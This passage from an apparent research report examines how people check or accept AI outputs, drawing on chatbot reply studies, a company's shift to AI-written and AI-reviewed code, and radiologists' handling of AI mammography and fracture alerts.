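Chatbot conversations show doubt more directly, because users sometimes question an answer in their next message. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's reply, drawn from two public collections, ShareChat and WildChat. The ShareChat conversations they used were with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, and users had shared them publicly. The WildChat conversations were with ChatGPT, and users had agreed to contribute them to research.

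A language model classified each reply. It first decided whether the answer made a claim or recommendation that someone could check, and whether the reply engaged with it. About 75% of pairs qualified. It then sorted the qualifying replies into three groups:

- Checking means asking for evidence or confirmation without offering a rival answer, as in "Are you sure?"
- Challenging means disputing the answer or proposing a correction, whether or not the user is right. A reply that both checks and challenges counts as challenging.
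- Accepting means going on without visibly doing either.

Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of qualifying pairs. The other 71.3% count as accepting, which means only that no check was visible. Biswas and Lin imagine a chatbot that says applications close on Friday, according to an official notice. A user who asks where the notice says this is checking, and one who replies that it says Monday is challenging. Another user might open the notice in a separate window, find that Friday is correct and ask for help with the form. That user would count as accepting, despite having checked more thoroughly than the one who asked the chatbot.

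The study also leaves out the last answer in each conversation if the user didn't reply to it. The user may have acted on that answer, or given up because of it.

The classification is imperfect. One person reviewed 200 replies from each of the three groups and agreed with 81% of the model's accepting labels, 89% of its checking labels and 92% of its challenging labels. The review wasn't designed to measure how many checks and challenges the model had missed, so the true share could differ from 28.7%.

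Even a perfect count wouldn't show whether people questioned the incorrect answers, because the researchers didn't assess which answers were correct. Questioning 28.7% of answers would be too little if the chatbots were wrong half the time, but mostly unnecessary if they were wrong once in 100 answers, except perhaps where a mistake could do serious harm.

The answers in these records also gave users little help in checking them. Of the qualifying answers, 31.9% were flagged for invoking research, experts, reports or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. A reviewer checked about 20 of the flagged answers and found that only two-thirds invoked an authority, which would lower the 31.9% to about 21%. The 1.33% leaves out some links that users could see on screen, because the released records omit them. The ChatGPT and Gemini records, for example, have no separate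 field for sources.

Users checked or challenged answers with web addresses more often, relative to how often they accepted them, than they did other answers. The links may have given people something to question, but users may also have asked for links on subjects where they already had doubts. These records can't separate the two explanations, as an experiment that added links at random could.

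A change in the average rate of questioning also doesn't necessarily mean that trust has changed. Long conversations with a lot of questioning were more than twice as common when they began with a request for technical help (14.0%) as when they began with a writing task (5.2%). If more people started using chatbots to write letters, users would appear to be growing less critical even if they questioned the chatbot as often as before on each kind of task.

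In WildChat, users questioned 20.1% of qualifying answers from one version of GPT-3.5 and 34.8% from a later model, a version of GPT-4o. If people questioned answers only in proportion to the number of mistakes, they would normally question a better model less often. But the later model may have had different users or harder tasks, and Biswas and Lin treat the comparison as exploratory.

### Code review at one company

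Later events sometimes show whether people were right to accept an AI's work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that colleagues normally review before it is merged. By the end of the study, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

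| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

Each month, the typical reviewer wrote about as many reviews with comments as before, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without a comment. This increase does not by itself show that reviewers had come to trust AI-written code.

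Reviewer overload is a better explanation. The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read. He and colleagues also compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Reviewers were no less likely to look at the AI-written ones, wrote about 9% more comments on them, and took about 20% longer between the first review and merging. So reviewers seem to have checked less of everything, rather than approving AI-written code more readily than other code.

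The code didn't become visibly worse. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the one or two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. Perhaps the skipped human reviews would have caught little, or the AI reviewers caught the same faults. These measures miss outages and code that is hard to maintain, so He and colleagues conclude only that quality didn't suddenly drop. Somebody also has to notice a fault before they can reverse or fix it, and fewer people were now reading the code.

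It is easier to record whether developers adopt a suggestion than whether the suggestion was right. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 16.7% of AI reviewers' suggestions about defects and 53.7% of human reviewers'. The low adoption of AI suggestions would be sensible if most of them were wrong or trivial, but harmful if they were right. The AI reviewers made about 33,000 such suggestions and the human reviewers only 616, so the humans may have been more selective about what they raised.

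### Cancer alerts that radiologists accept or reject

Medical records come closer to the measurements that researchers need. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 screening sites in Germany. Radiologists using the AI software first read each mammogram without an alert. If the radiologist saw nothing suspicious but the AI rated the image highly suspicious, the software showed an alert and marked the area. Every alert therefore records a disagreement and the radiologist's first answer.

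Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077 (48%). Further tests confirmed cancer in 204 of the accepted cases. The second radiologist who reads each mammogram might have caught some of these cancers anyway, but the benefit is clear. We can't yet tell whether radiologists were good at choosing which alerts to accept, because nobody knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were for women who had cancer. The table shows how much the answer depends on that count.

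| Cancer rate among rejected alerts, if it were | Right alerts accepted | False alarms accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 19%, the same as among accepted alerts | 48% | 48% |
| 5% | 78% | 44% |
| 1% | 94% | 43% |

In the first row, radiologists can't tell right alerts from false alarms at all. In the last, they catch nearly every cancer that the AI flags. An accepted alert counts as right in the table only if it led to a diagnosis. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow the women for two to three years, which should show how many of the rejected alerts were right.

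The software also tagged the least suspicious mammograms as normal. Radiologists using it spent a median of 16 seconds on these, compared with 30 seconds on mammograms with neither a tag nor an alert. They found 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms tagged normal, or 13 per 100,000. When radiologists read mammograms without the AI viewer, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 that the AI had classed as normal, or 23 per 100,000. The tag may therefore have led radiologists to overlook some cancers. But both groups had few cancers, and the two sets of mammograms may have differed in other ways.

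Radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer, and Eisemann and colleagues learned during the study that some used it for the mammograms tagged normal, then switched to other software for the rest. These radiologists switched because the AI viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images together, and because its annotations didn't display properly in their colleagues' software. Someone who saw only a log of AI use could have concluded that they trusted the AI only with easy cases.

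The same choice distorted the comparison of results by raising the proportion of women with cancer in the group without AI. After statistical correction, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, a difference of 17.6%. So the software probably helped overall, even if some radiologists relied too much on the "normal" tag.

A Swedish screening trial of nearly 55,000 women provides clearer evidence of underreliance. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* reports that doctors called women back for further tests after 4.6% of the flags raised only by the AI, compared with 14.2% of those raised only by a radiologist. Of the women called back, 22% of those flagged by the AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by a radiologist. These rates imply about ten diagnoses per 1,000 AI flags and five per 1,000 radiologist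 flags, even though doctors acted on the AI's flags only a third as often. Neither figure includes cancers in women who weren't called back.

Besides being reluctant to follow the AI, radiologists in the trial may have had trouble telling its correct flags from its wrong ones, which a general increase in trust would not fix. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the trial's earlier results had raised concerns that radiologists agreed with the AI too often when its flags were wrong and too rarely when they were right.

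### Fractures and optional AI

Records are more informative when someone checks the AI outputs that people rejected as well as those they accepted. In *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues (2026) had a specialist re-examine X-rays from emergency patients at one hospital where, in February 2024, radiologists could choose whether to consult a fracture-detecting AI.

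The radiologists' final reports differed from the AI's output on 144 of 1,143 findings. The AI was right in 76 of these cases and the radiologists in 68. The AI found 57 fractures that the radiologists missed, and the radiologists found 37 that the AI missed. The other 50 disagreements were false alarms by one or the other.

The totals also imply that the radiologists and the AI were never wrong about the same finding. No report repeated one of the AI's mistakes, so there was no overreliance by the ordinary definition. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, by contrast, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. But the radiologists here made little use of the AI's strengths. They detected 90.0% of fractures, while the AI alone detected 93.5% and radiologists working without it three months earlier detected 89.0%. The one-point gain could easily be due to chance.

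The records don't show whether the radiologists consulted the AI, or what they thought before they did. For some of the 57 missed fractures, radiologists may have seen the AI's correct finding and rejected it, and for others they may never have looked at it. Better explanations might help when a radiologist rejects a correct finding, but they wouldn't help when the radiologist never sees it.
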